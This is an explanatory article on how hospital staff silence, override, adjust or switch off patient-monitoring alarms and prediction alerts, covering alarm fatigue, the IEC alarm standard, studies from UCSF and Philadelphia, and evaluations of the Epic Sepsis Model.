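# Human override of automated patient monitoring in hospitals

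## Alarms, alerts and the ways staff can overrule them

Hospitals monitor many patients with devices and software that alert a nurse or doctor when a reading or calculation suggests danger. Some alerts are wrong, and some patients get worse without triggering one. Staff therefore need ways to question such a system, silence it, overrule it or switch it off. These range from a nurse muting an alarm to hospital management permanently withdrawing software.

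An *alarm* is a signal from a medical device that a measured value, or the device itself, needs attention. An *alert* is a message from software, produced by a rule or a prediction model, that a patient may need action. "Alerts" is also the general word for both. In their review of nurses' digital work, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) distinguish the two because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

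### What the systems measure

The simplest kind of monitoring is the threshold alarm. A bedside monitor measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the oxygen in the blood as a percentage of the most it could carry), and it sounds when a value crosses a limit. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit where the default limits were 50 and 120 heartbeats a minute, 8 and 30 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation of 88%. The monitor also sounds for technical faults, such as a loose lead. IEC (2020), an amendment to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical alarm systems, ranks alarms by how staff should respond. A high-priority alarm means they should stop what they are doing, a medium-priority one means they should rearrange their current work, and a low-priority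 one means they only need to plan for later.

Prediction software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the patient's electronic record into a score that estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate or has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). It issues an alert when the score passes a preset threshold, which can happen even when every individual reading is in range. A nurse can check a pulse reading by hand but has no similarly direct way to check the score.

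Wearable sensors, usually patches or wristbands, continuously send readings from patients on ordinary wards, where a nurse would otherwise take them every few hours. Xie and colleagues report that whether staff take up continuous monitoring depends on how its alarms behave, on staffing, and on how well it fits the ward's existing arrangements for calling help. Cameras can also monitor movement, using software that analyses the images and alerts staff when, for example, a patient at risk of falling starts to climb out of bed.

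### How often an alert is correct

Each of these systems has to draw a line somewhere between patients who get an alert and patients who do not. Two figures describe how well the line works. *Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system issues an alert. *Specificity* is the share of the other patients for whom it issues none. Neither gives the figure that matters most to a nurse with an alert in front of her, which is the chance that this one is right. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate, then:

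positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 (5%) deteriorate, and each patient triggers at most one alert. A system with 80% sensitivity flags 40 of those 50. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 950 patients who don't deteriorate, producing 95 false alerts. Only 40 of the 135 alerts, about 30%, are therefore correct, despite the system's seemingly good sensitivity and specificity. The table also shows results for a stricter threshold, and for the original threshold in a hospital where only 1% of patients deteriorate.

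| Invented case, 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alerts | Patients missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% deteriorate; sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 40 | 95 | 10 | about 30% |
| 5% deteriorate; sensitivity 60%, specificity 97% | 30 | about 29 | 20 | about 51% |
| 1% deteriorate; sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | 8 | 99 | 2 | about 7% |

The stricter threshold removes more than two-thirds of the false alerts, but ten more patients deteriorate without an alert. Whether that is a good trade is a matter of judgment that depends on how much a false alert burdens the staff and how likely they are to notice those ten patients on their own.

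The arithmetic also depends on what "correct" means, and people disagree about that. A monitor can accurately measure a fast heart rate that the patient's doctors already know about. The IEC counts an alarm as clinically actionable only if a panel of experts would agree that staff had to act within the time its priority implies to prevent harm. An alarm about something the nurse already knows fails that test. Examining the patient or correcting a badly set limit can count as action under the IEC definition. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* adapts that definition and counts neither, so the same night of alarms would get a lower score there.

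### Why staff need to be able to intervene

A monitor registers a heart rate of 140 but not the reason for it, while a nurse in the room can see that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom or that an electrode is hanging off. Notes to *Subclause 6.8.1* of the IEC standard list ordinary situations in which staff may want to stop an alarm: part of the equipment is not in use or not working, one measurement keeps producing false alarms, or everyone already knows that the value is out of range. According to the notes, continuous signals also make people worse at their tasks and at detecting a new alarm.

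Accuracy also depends on the patients. In the last row of the table, the share of correct alerts drops from 30% to 7% because fewer patients are in danger, even though the hospital uses the same software with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity can also fall when a hospital changes its treatments or record-keeping. Xie and colleagues want hospitals to watch for this drift in AI tools and to compare performance across groups of patients and across shifts. Until hospitals do, the staff who receive the alerts may be the only people able to notice a decline.

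Alarm equipment can also fail. If a system is meant to guarantee that alarms reach remote devices, the IEC standard requires it to raise a technical alarm when the connection fails. A one-way pager cannot confirm that an alarm arrived, so the standard requires it to carry a warning that staff must not rely on it for alarms. When an alarm fails to arrive, staff have nothing to override, and they need to be free to call for help on their own judgement, even without an alert.

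### From silencing a sound to suspending a system

The smallest intervention is to *silence* an alarm, which stops the sound while the monitoring continues. The nurse or doctor at the bedside can usually do this without asking anyone, since the IEC standard requires every alarm system to offer at least one way of stopping its signals. A silenced alarm no longer alerts staff who are looking elsewhere. A unit can also silence one kind of alarm for everybody. In 2014, the intensive care unit with the default limits described above turned off the sound for certain extra heartbeats but kept the visual signal.

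Button labels have caused confusion because, according to the notes on *Subclause 6.8*, manufacturers used "silence" for both a temporary and a permanent state, and "alarm" sometimes for the sound alone and sometimes for sound and light together. The standards committee settled on four names. "Audio paused" and "audio off" stop only the sound, while "alarm paused" and "alarm off" stop the visual signal too. Only the paused states end by themselves. Only the two audio states are silencing in the sense used here. In the two alarm states, IEC allows the device to stop processing the signal altogether, and then its log has no record of the alarm that would have sounded. In the unit studied in *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, one button pauses every alarm for up to three minutes, which is useful while staff turn a patient over. If they walk away without ending the pause,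 nothing will sound for the rest of it.

To *acknowledge* an alert is to signal that a person has received it. Whoever carries the phone or stands at the screen can do so. Where software passes unanswered alerts to a colleague, an acknowledgement ends that escalation, and the patient loses the second person whether or not the first has gone anywhere near the bed. (Device manuals may use the word differently. In the IEC standard, "acknowledged" means that someone has stopped the sound of a current alarm, and the term for taking charge of it is "responsibility accepted".)

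An *override* is a decision not to give a particular patient the response an alert calls for, such as a blood test or a doctor's visit. The nurse or doctor looking after that patient normally makes this decision. Monitoring continues, and later alerts can still arrive.

*Changing a limit* has a broader effect, because it applies to every later alarm until someone changes the limit back. If a nurse raises the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 140, a heart rate of 135 will not trigger the alarm, even if it lasts all night. Nurses in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* adjusted limits in consultation with physicians, and nurses in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* regarded repeated adjustment as part of their clinical reasoning. But *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed heart-rate limits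 for only half of the patients studied, typically in reaction to alarms and too late.

To *deactivate* an alert or monitoring function is to turn it off for one patient or one unit. The patient loses that warning entirely, and possibly the record of it, so manufacturers and hospitals restrict deactivation more tightly. According to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety*, some monitors let staff turn off all yellow alarms but not the red ones. The IEC clause on *Global indefinite ALARM SIGNAL inactivation states* covers switches that turn off every alarm about a patient indefinitely. It requires a reminder signal and lets only the hospital decide whether the switch works at all.

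Hospitals decide much of the rest through local policy. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026 for the American hospitals the Commission accredits, require each hospital to write down who may set, change or turn "off" the limits of its most important alarms, and when staff may disable a signal. The Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) explained that the original version of this goal did not generally cover nurse-call systems or alerts from hospital software, so a hospital could comply without deciding who was allowed to turn off a prediction model.

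The largest step is to *suspend* a whole monitoring system across the hospital, temporarily or permanently. A nurse on shift can ask for this but usually can't do it. Management usually decides, together with the clinical leaders and technical staff responsible for the system. Every patient loses the system at once, including those whose alerts would have been correct, and the wards rely on their own observations and any other equipment they have.

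### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

Having the power to intervene does not mean that staff will use it well, and they can go wrong in opposite directions.

*Alarm fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), a nursing editorial, describes a typical case. A nurse on a night shift receives her third sepsis alert for patients who seem stable when she examines them. After dozens of false alerts over the preceding weeks, dismissing them has become a reflex. If the next alert is correct, she may dismiss that one too. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, cites 187 warnings per patient per day in one hospital's intensive care beds. The Joint Commission had 98 reports of alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, and 80 of those events ended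 in a death. The reports do not establish how often such events occur, and the total does not separate fatigue from alarms that were broken or badly set.

*Automation bias* is relying too much on automated advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by failing to act when the system gives no alert. In Limongi's other scene, an inexperienced member of staff notices that a patient is getting subtly worse but delays telling anyone because the system has flagged nothing, which is an error of omission. A doctor who starts antibiotics because of a sepsis alert, when the examination points to something else, makes an error of commission. Limongi's scenes are illustrations rather than data, but researchers have tested for automation bias in experiments.

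Reducing alert fatigue can make automation bias more dangerous. Under the stricter threshold in the table, staff receive about 59 alerts instead of 135, and roughly half are correct, so staff have good reason to take each one seriously. But twice as many patients deteriorate without an alert, and a nurse who has learned to trust the system is less likely to look for them.

### Why an override is not an error in itself

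Overrides are easy for hospitals to count, but the count alone is a poor measure of fatigue or carelessness. Of the 135 alerts in the first row of the table, 95 are false. A nurse with perfect judgement would override only those 95, an override rate of 70%. A nurse who overrode 95 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would on average dismiss 28 of the 40 patients who were deteriorating. A nurse who overrode nothing would have a rate of zero and would act on all 95 false alerts.

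Xie and colleagues likewise say that an override in a real hospital may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception, bad timing or a sound clinical decision. The best numbers come from prescribing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Because these ranges are so wide, the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. The prescribing figures also do not transfer directly to patient monitoring, where the patient may be getting worse by the minute.

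Some overrides harm patients. All five studies in that review that looked at adverse drug effects linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these effects. AHRQ PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

How quickly doctors close an alert is also a poor measure of alert fatigue. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, mostly about alerts on prescribing and routine care. Some compared clearing messages to a game of whack-a-mole. But some alerts that doctors closed within moments were still useful, because they prompted a thought and were easy to read. Other doctors read alerts carefully and felt fatigued because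 it took so long to work out what to do. A hospital that used click logs to measure fatigue would therefore count some useful alerts as signs of fatigue and overlook doctors who were tired from careful reading.

A hospital can tell a good override from a bad one only if it knows why the clinician disagreed and what happened to the patient afterwards. Xie and colleagues recommend tracking both, along with how many alerts each group of staff receives. Limongi proposes letting nurses record disagreements with a single click and using those records to recalibrate the model. He warns against requiring a written justification each time, because that makes it easier for nurses to agree with the system than to disagree, even when they think it is wrong.

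## Bedside monitor alarms and who may turn them off

The figure of 187 warnings per patient per day, which AHRQ PSNet cites, comes from five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all 2,558,760 alarms that the units' bedside monitors generated in March 2013, and reported the results in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). The units had 77 beds, held about 66 patients on an average day, and treated 461 people that month.

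Drew and colleagues calculated the figure of 187 audible alarms per patient per day by dividing only the 381,560 audible alarms by the average number of patients and the 31 days. AHRQ PSNet mistakenly presents it as the average for all 2.5 million alarms, which would be about 1,250. Most of the 2.5 million were silent text messages on a screen. The researchers counted these because nurses see them too and have to decide whether to act. Some of them matter a good deal. "Artifact", for example, means that the heart signal is noisy, and if the noise continues, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms.

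### How many of the alarms were false

Because 2.5 million alarms were too many to check by hand, four nurse researchers examined all 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alert. They looked at the heart's electrical signal in seven leads (the different views that the electrodes give) and, when needed, at blood pressure and oxygen readings. An alarm for asystole (a stopped heart) counted as false if the patient's blood pressure had not dropped or if any of the seven leads showed a heartbeat. Pairs of researchers independently rated 300 of the alarms and agreed on 95% of them.

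They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share was 97% for one kind of slow rhythm, 67% for asystole, and 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. A single patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most leads, produced 45% of all the alarms they examined, so the 88.8% describes the month's alarms as a whole, not those at a typical bed. It also excludes alarms for oxygen, breathing and blood pressure.

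Even a true alarm could be useless. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can kill, but treatment guidelines call for action in hospital only when it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Of the remaining 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening, and they came from six patients, five of whom died. Staff had received 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms in the month, so about one in 320 was for an emergency of this kind.

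Many of the false alarms had mundane causes. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one lead showed a clear heartbeat, which the monitor could have detected if its software had used all seven leads. Only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. One patient with a persistently irregular rhythm had a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the monitor's upper alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

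Newer counts from very different places are also high. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The researchers inferred that many were unwarranted, which is plausible, though a short alarm is not necessarily false.

### Whether frequent alarms slow nurses down

The best evidence on response times comes from video recordings at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The first study, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, ran from August 2012 to July 2013. The researchers used up to six cameras in each patient's room to film 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as actionable if it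 was accurate and staff either intervened, consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so. By that definition, 87.1% of alarms about patients were non-actionable in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward.

The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no nurse or doctor in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. To look for alarm fatigue, they grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had triggered in the preceding two hours.

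| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times lengthen with each increase in alarm exposure. On the ward, the median is lowest in the group with the highest exposure, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. In a statistical model the researchers fitted to the same data, response times rise steadily in both places, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The highest-exposure group is small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and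 58 on the ward, and chance could explain the difference between it and the middle group.

Bonafide and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with alarm fatigue. They had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may just be busier. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them. Nurses might also respond slowly without being fatigued. On a ward where 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse can reasonably take her time over the next one, and she may also know that this child keeps kicking off the sensor. A patient who does need help is in the same danger either way, but the remedy differs. Rest might help a tired nurse, but a nurse who is going by the odds will respond faster only if a larger share of alarms needs action.

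A second study supports the idea that nurses distinguish between important and unimportant alarms. Between 2014 and 2015, researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), the recordings contained 11,745 alarms and the median response time was 10.4 minutes, but the nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. The hospital's summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, takes this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. Fifty alarms is a small sample for that conclusion, and the average could hide a long delay.

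What nurses knew about a patient affected how quickly they responded to alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports response times of 5.3 minutes for children with complex medical needs and 11.1 minutes for other children. Nurses also responded faster if they had already responded to an alarm from the same child, if they had only one patient, or if no family member was in the room. Those with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues. In a separate observational study, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), nurses also used clinical details and context to decide how to respond, and few of their responses led to treatment.

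Responses in the second Philadelphia study also became slightly slower with each hour of the shift. Alarm fatigue building up over the day could explain this, but so could ordinary tiredness. Because alarms accumulate as the hours pass, the trend alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Evidence from Sweden suggests a much smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and each extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of one more second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour were associated with the same delay. But the study measured when staff confirmed an alarm, which a nurse may be able to do without examining the patient, whereas the Philadelphia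 cameras recorded when she actually looked. Staff could therefore confirm alarms quickly and still be slow to visit patients.

### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital

In 2010 a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston died after someone had turned off an alarm on the patient's heart monitor. Other alarms still worked. Drew and colleagues report that the monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that investigated, concluded that the nurses' failure to recall the alarms indicated alarm fatigue, which had contributed to the death.

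An alarm had been turned off, and other alarms had sounded without anyone responding. These problems call for different remedies. A ban on turning the alarm off would have addressed only the first. Reducing unnecessary alarms might have helped with the second, but it would not have restored an alarm that was off. The agency's finding also depends on what nurses remembered. Nurses who don't recall an alarm may never have heard it, or may have dismissed it so routinely that they forgot it.

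An alarm that has been turned off is hard for other people to notice, because a working alarm is also silent when the patient is well. The person who turned it off knows, but may later forget. A nurse who takes over the patient's care has to find out from a colleague or from the monitor.

The case was one of many. AHRQ PSNet cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to monitor alarms. An investigation of this kind can show that such deaths happen repeatedly, but not their rate per patient or whether that rate is rising.

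### Changing the defaults

Boston Medical Center tried to reduce the number of alarms from telemetry, in which patients wear small heart monitors that transmit to a central station. The hospital changed the default alarm settings and let nurses adjust the limits for their own patients. Whalen and colleagues described the project in 2014.

One of the project's changes seems counterproductive. Drew and colleagues report that it raised the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of beats from the lower chambers of the heart at a moderate rate, to the highest level, "crisis", so that nurses would look at each alarm when it occurred. Drew and colleagues object that patients tolerate this rhythm well and that guidelines recommend no treatment for it. In their own units at UCSF, the rhythm had set off 4,361 audible alarms in a month, of which 95% were false and none accompanied a cardiac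 arrest. UCSF therefore changed the alarm to a silent message and expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

A nurse who has to walk to the bed may find and fix a loose electrode or a badly set limit, which stops the alarms. A silent message spares her the walk, but the electrode may stay loose. Going by the UCSF figures, though, a crisis alarm for this rhythm would send nurses to the bedside thousands of times for something they wouldn't treat, so the Boston setting makes sense only if those visits quickly reduce the number of alarms.

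The Boston project compared alarms before and after the change, which is how hospitals usually judge such projects. This can show that alarms became rarer, but it is weaker evidence that the new settings were the reason. Staffing, patients and habits change over the same months, and staff who know their unit is running an alarm project may pay more attention to alarms whatever the settings.

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a 56-bed unit that installed software to help nurses adjust alarm limits. When someone silenced an alarm at the bedside, the software opened a window in which the nurse could change the limit if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or if the reading had been outside its limit for more than a fifth of that time. Between the two months before installation and the two months after, medium-priority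 heart-rate alarms fell by 9.3%, breathing-rate alarms by 11.8% and arterial-pressure alarms by 15.9%, while oxygen alarms did not change. The total number of medium- and high-priority alarms fell only from about 155 to 151 per bed per day.

The nurses nonetheless reported spending less time on non-actionable alarms. They had also just received training on the subject from Philips, which makes the software and employed at least one of the researchers. Patients in the second period were less alert on average than those in the first, and staff monitored many more hours of arterial pressure.

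The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none connected with alarms in either period, which is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. With no such events among the 659 patients in the second period, the highest plausible rate by a standard rule of thumb is 3 divided by 659, or about 1 in 220, and a hospital would want to know about much smaller risks. Other changes have been studied for their effect on noise but not on patients. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of old recordings in which waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding an alarm would have removed 70% of the alarms, but nobody had checked how the longer wait would have affected patients. Drew and colleagues were also completing a randomized trial of a 20-second delay for oxygen alarms combined with a lower limit of 88% instead of 90%. Random assignment reduces the risk, present in a before-and-after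 study, that changes in patients or staffing explain the results.

### What the alarm standard lets staff turn off

The alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, has an "acknowledged" state in addition to two audio states and two alarm states. Its 2020 amendment defines timed and untimed forms of the acknowledged state.

| State | Sound | Visual signal | If a new alarm begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
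| Audio paused | Stops | Continues | No sound | By itself, after a set time |
| Audio off | Stops | Continues | No sound | When someone ends it |
| Alarm paused | Stops | Stops | No signal | By itself, after a set time |
| Alarm off | Stops | Stops | No signal | When someone ends it |
| Acknowledged, timed | Stops for current alarms | Continues | Sounds normally | When the problem ends or the time runs out |
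| Acknowledged, untimed | Stops for current alarms | Continues | Sounds normally | When the problem ends, however long that takes |

For the first four states, the column on new alarms refers to those that the nurse has included in the pause or switched off.

"Acknowledged" is in one way the safest of these, because it silences only alarms that are already active. A nurse who silences an alarm for a fast heart rate will still hear one if the patient's oxygen drops. Without a time limit, however, the alarm can stay silent while the original problem gets worse. If the upper limit is 120 and the nurse acknowledges an alarm at 125, a climb to 140 over the next two hours won't bring the sound back, because the rate never fell below 120 and the original alarm is still active. A separate alarm for extremely fast rates may sound eventually. Until then, staff depend on someone looking at the screen,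 and the nurse who pressed the button may have gone home. A time limit would turn the sound back on, so staff would have to look again.

The argument for the untimed form is that a nurse who is already treating the problem gains nothing from being alerted to it every few minutes. The IEC counts such an alarm as non-actionable and warns that non-actionable alarms are bad for performance and safety.

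The general standard permits both timed and untimed forms and leaves the choice to the committees that write rules for particular devices. IEC (2017), a technical report for those committees, provides model wording for prohibiting the untimed form and for limiting how long a pause may last. It also has a clause requiring reminder signals, which repeat at intervals while an alarm is off or paused. Reminders address the problem in the Massachusetts General case because they reach people who were not there when a colleague pressed the button.

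The IEC amendment lets manufacturers include an alarm log but does not require one. A log for staff to use must record every high- and medium-priority alarm, but it only "should" record when someone paused an alarm or switched it off. Those entries need a time but not the person's name. A log meant for the hospital must also record every change of settings, and it must prevent staff and management from editing or deleting anything. Whether investigators can establish after a death when someone paused or switched off an alarm therefore depends on which monitor the hospital bought.

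Some hospitals turn off all sound at the bedside because the alarms go to staff elsewhere. If the connection fails, the standard requires the bedside monitor to turn its own audible alarms back on automatically.

### Who gets to decide

The Joint Commission has required US hospitals to work on alarm safety since 2014. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* identifies the original rule as NPSG.06.01.01 and links it to fatal incidents that the Commission and the Food and Drug Administration had attributed to alarm fatigue. The 2026 version, in the National Performance Goals, requires a written policy but lets each hospital decide who may turn alarms off.

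Hospitals differ on whether nurses may change alarm limits themselves. On the Philadelphia ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, doctors picked one of four sets of limits according to the child's age, and a nurse needed a doctor's order to change them. This rule is awkward where 99% of alarms call for no action, because the nurse who hears the alarms can't correct the limit that causes them. Unless she finds a doctor, she can only silence them or let them ring. The rule does protect against a nurse who widens a limit to reduce noise and misses a child getting worse. Boston Medical Center accepted that risk and let nurses change the limits.

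At UCSF, the hospital set the defaults, and nurses could change limits for their patients and turn some less serious alarms into silent messages. Nobody at the hospital could change the technical alarms, such as the one for a failed sensor, because the manufacturer had fixed them. The patient with 211 alarms an hour was in one of these units, and the nurse could have stopped most of those alarms, but nobody did.

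Drew and colleagues put part of the responsibility on manufacturers. They propose a monitor that detects a heart rate averaging 135 against a limit of 130 and offers the nurse a higher limit. The small reductions in the Philips study suggest that a prompt like this won't do much by itself. That study did not test the second part of the proposal, in which the monitor would offer to restore the old limit once treatment has brought the rate down to 90, so that a change made for one afternoon would not still be in force a week later.

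## A sepsis prediction model that a hospital switched off

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs while responding to a severe infection. Doctors can tell afterwards that a patient had sepsis, but often not while it is developing, as Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan's health system explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Waiting to treat sepsis until the diagnosis is certain is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports about 1.7 million adult hospitalizations for sepsis a year in the United States, and links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The treatment is mainly antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and giving it to everyone who might have sepsis isn't safe either. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse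 who refused to give a patient fluids after a sepsis alert because the patient's kidneys were failing. Hospitals have therefore looked for software that identifies early which patients to treat.

### How the score becomes an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic record software more than half of American hospitals use. (Epic's separate Deterioration Index estimates the risk of getting worse from any cause.) The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information about the patient, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

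probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here the *x*'s are the entries in the patient's record and the *b*'s are the weights. Epic estimated the weights from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Singh says in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, that Michigan's threshold for inpatients is 6, and that many other hospitals use 5 or 6. Taken literally, a score of 6 means that 94 out of 100 such patients will not develop sepsis in that time. Even a perfectly calibrated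 model would therefore give mostly false alerts for patients who had only just reached the threshold.

### What the Michigan evaluation found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes and clinical signs. The alerts were live on two hospital units, so for most patients the results describe the alerts that their scores would have triggered.

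| Hospitalizations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 (no alert) | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the hospitalizations, so the formula for positive predictive value gives:

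(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

About 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. The journal first printed this number as 15, and *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected it, though some news reports still carry the old number. The figure of eight applies if staff respond only to a patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have to evaluate 109 patients per case if they went back every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

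The model did better than chance. Flagging 18% of patients at random would catch 18% of the sepsis cases, and the model caught almost twice that. But the risk of sepsis was only slightly lower for patients without an alert (5.4%) than for all patients (6.6%), so a nurse would have been wrong to relax because the software had flagged nothing.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. They found a value of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

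Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis. The model flagged 843 of them, and only 183 of those had not received antibiotics in time. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway. The model could therefore have helped 183 patients, or one in every 38 who triggered an alert.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement published in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that hospitals set their own thresholds and that a higher threshold, which gives fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. It also pointed out that staff might have missed those 183 patients without the model.

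The second point is fair, since 183 people is a substantial number when each hour matters. The first is a weak defense of the model, because a higher threshold would reduce the 6,128 false alerts but couldn't add any correct ones, and the model was already failing to flag two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

According to the University of Michigan, Singh attributed the gap to differences in definitions rather than an error in Epic's calculation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores that came after clinicians had already acted, when even an accurate warning would give the doctor no new information.

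Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that in a later study, the model's accuracy was 62% when researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis. The first version's inputs did include antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribed them could raise the score that was meant to alert her. Epic responded that hospitals using the model had published evidence of better patient outcomes.

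The model performed poorly outside Michigan too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, using the same threshold of 6. Within a six-hour window, the model flagged 14.7% of the sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals with the most to gain from a good warning.

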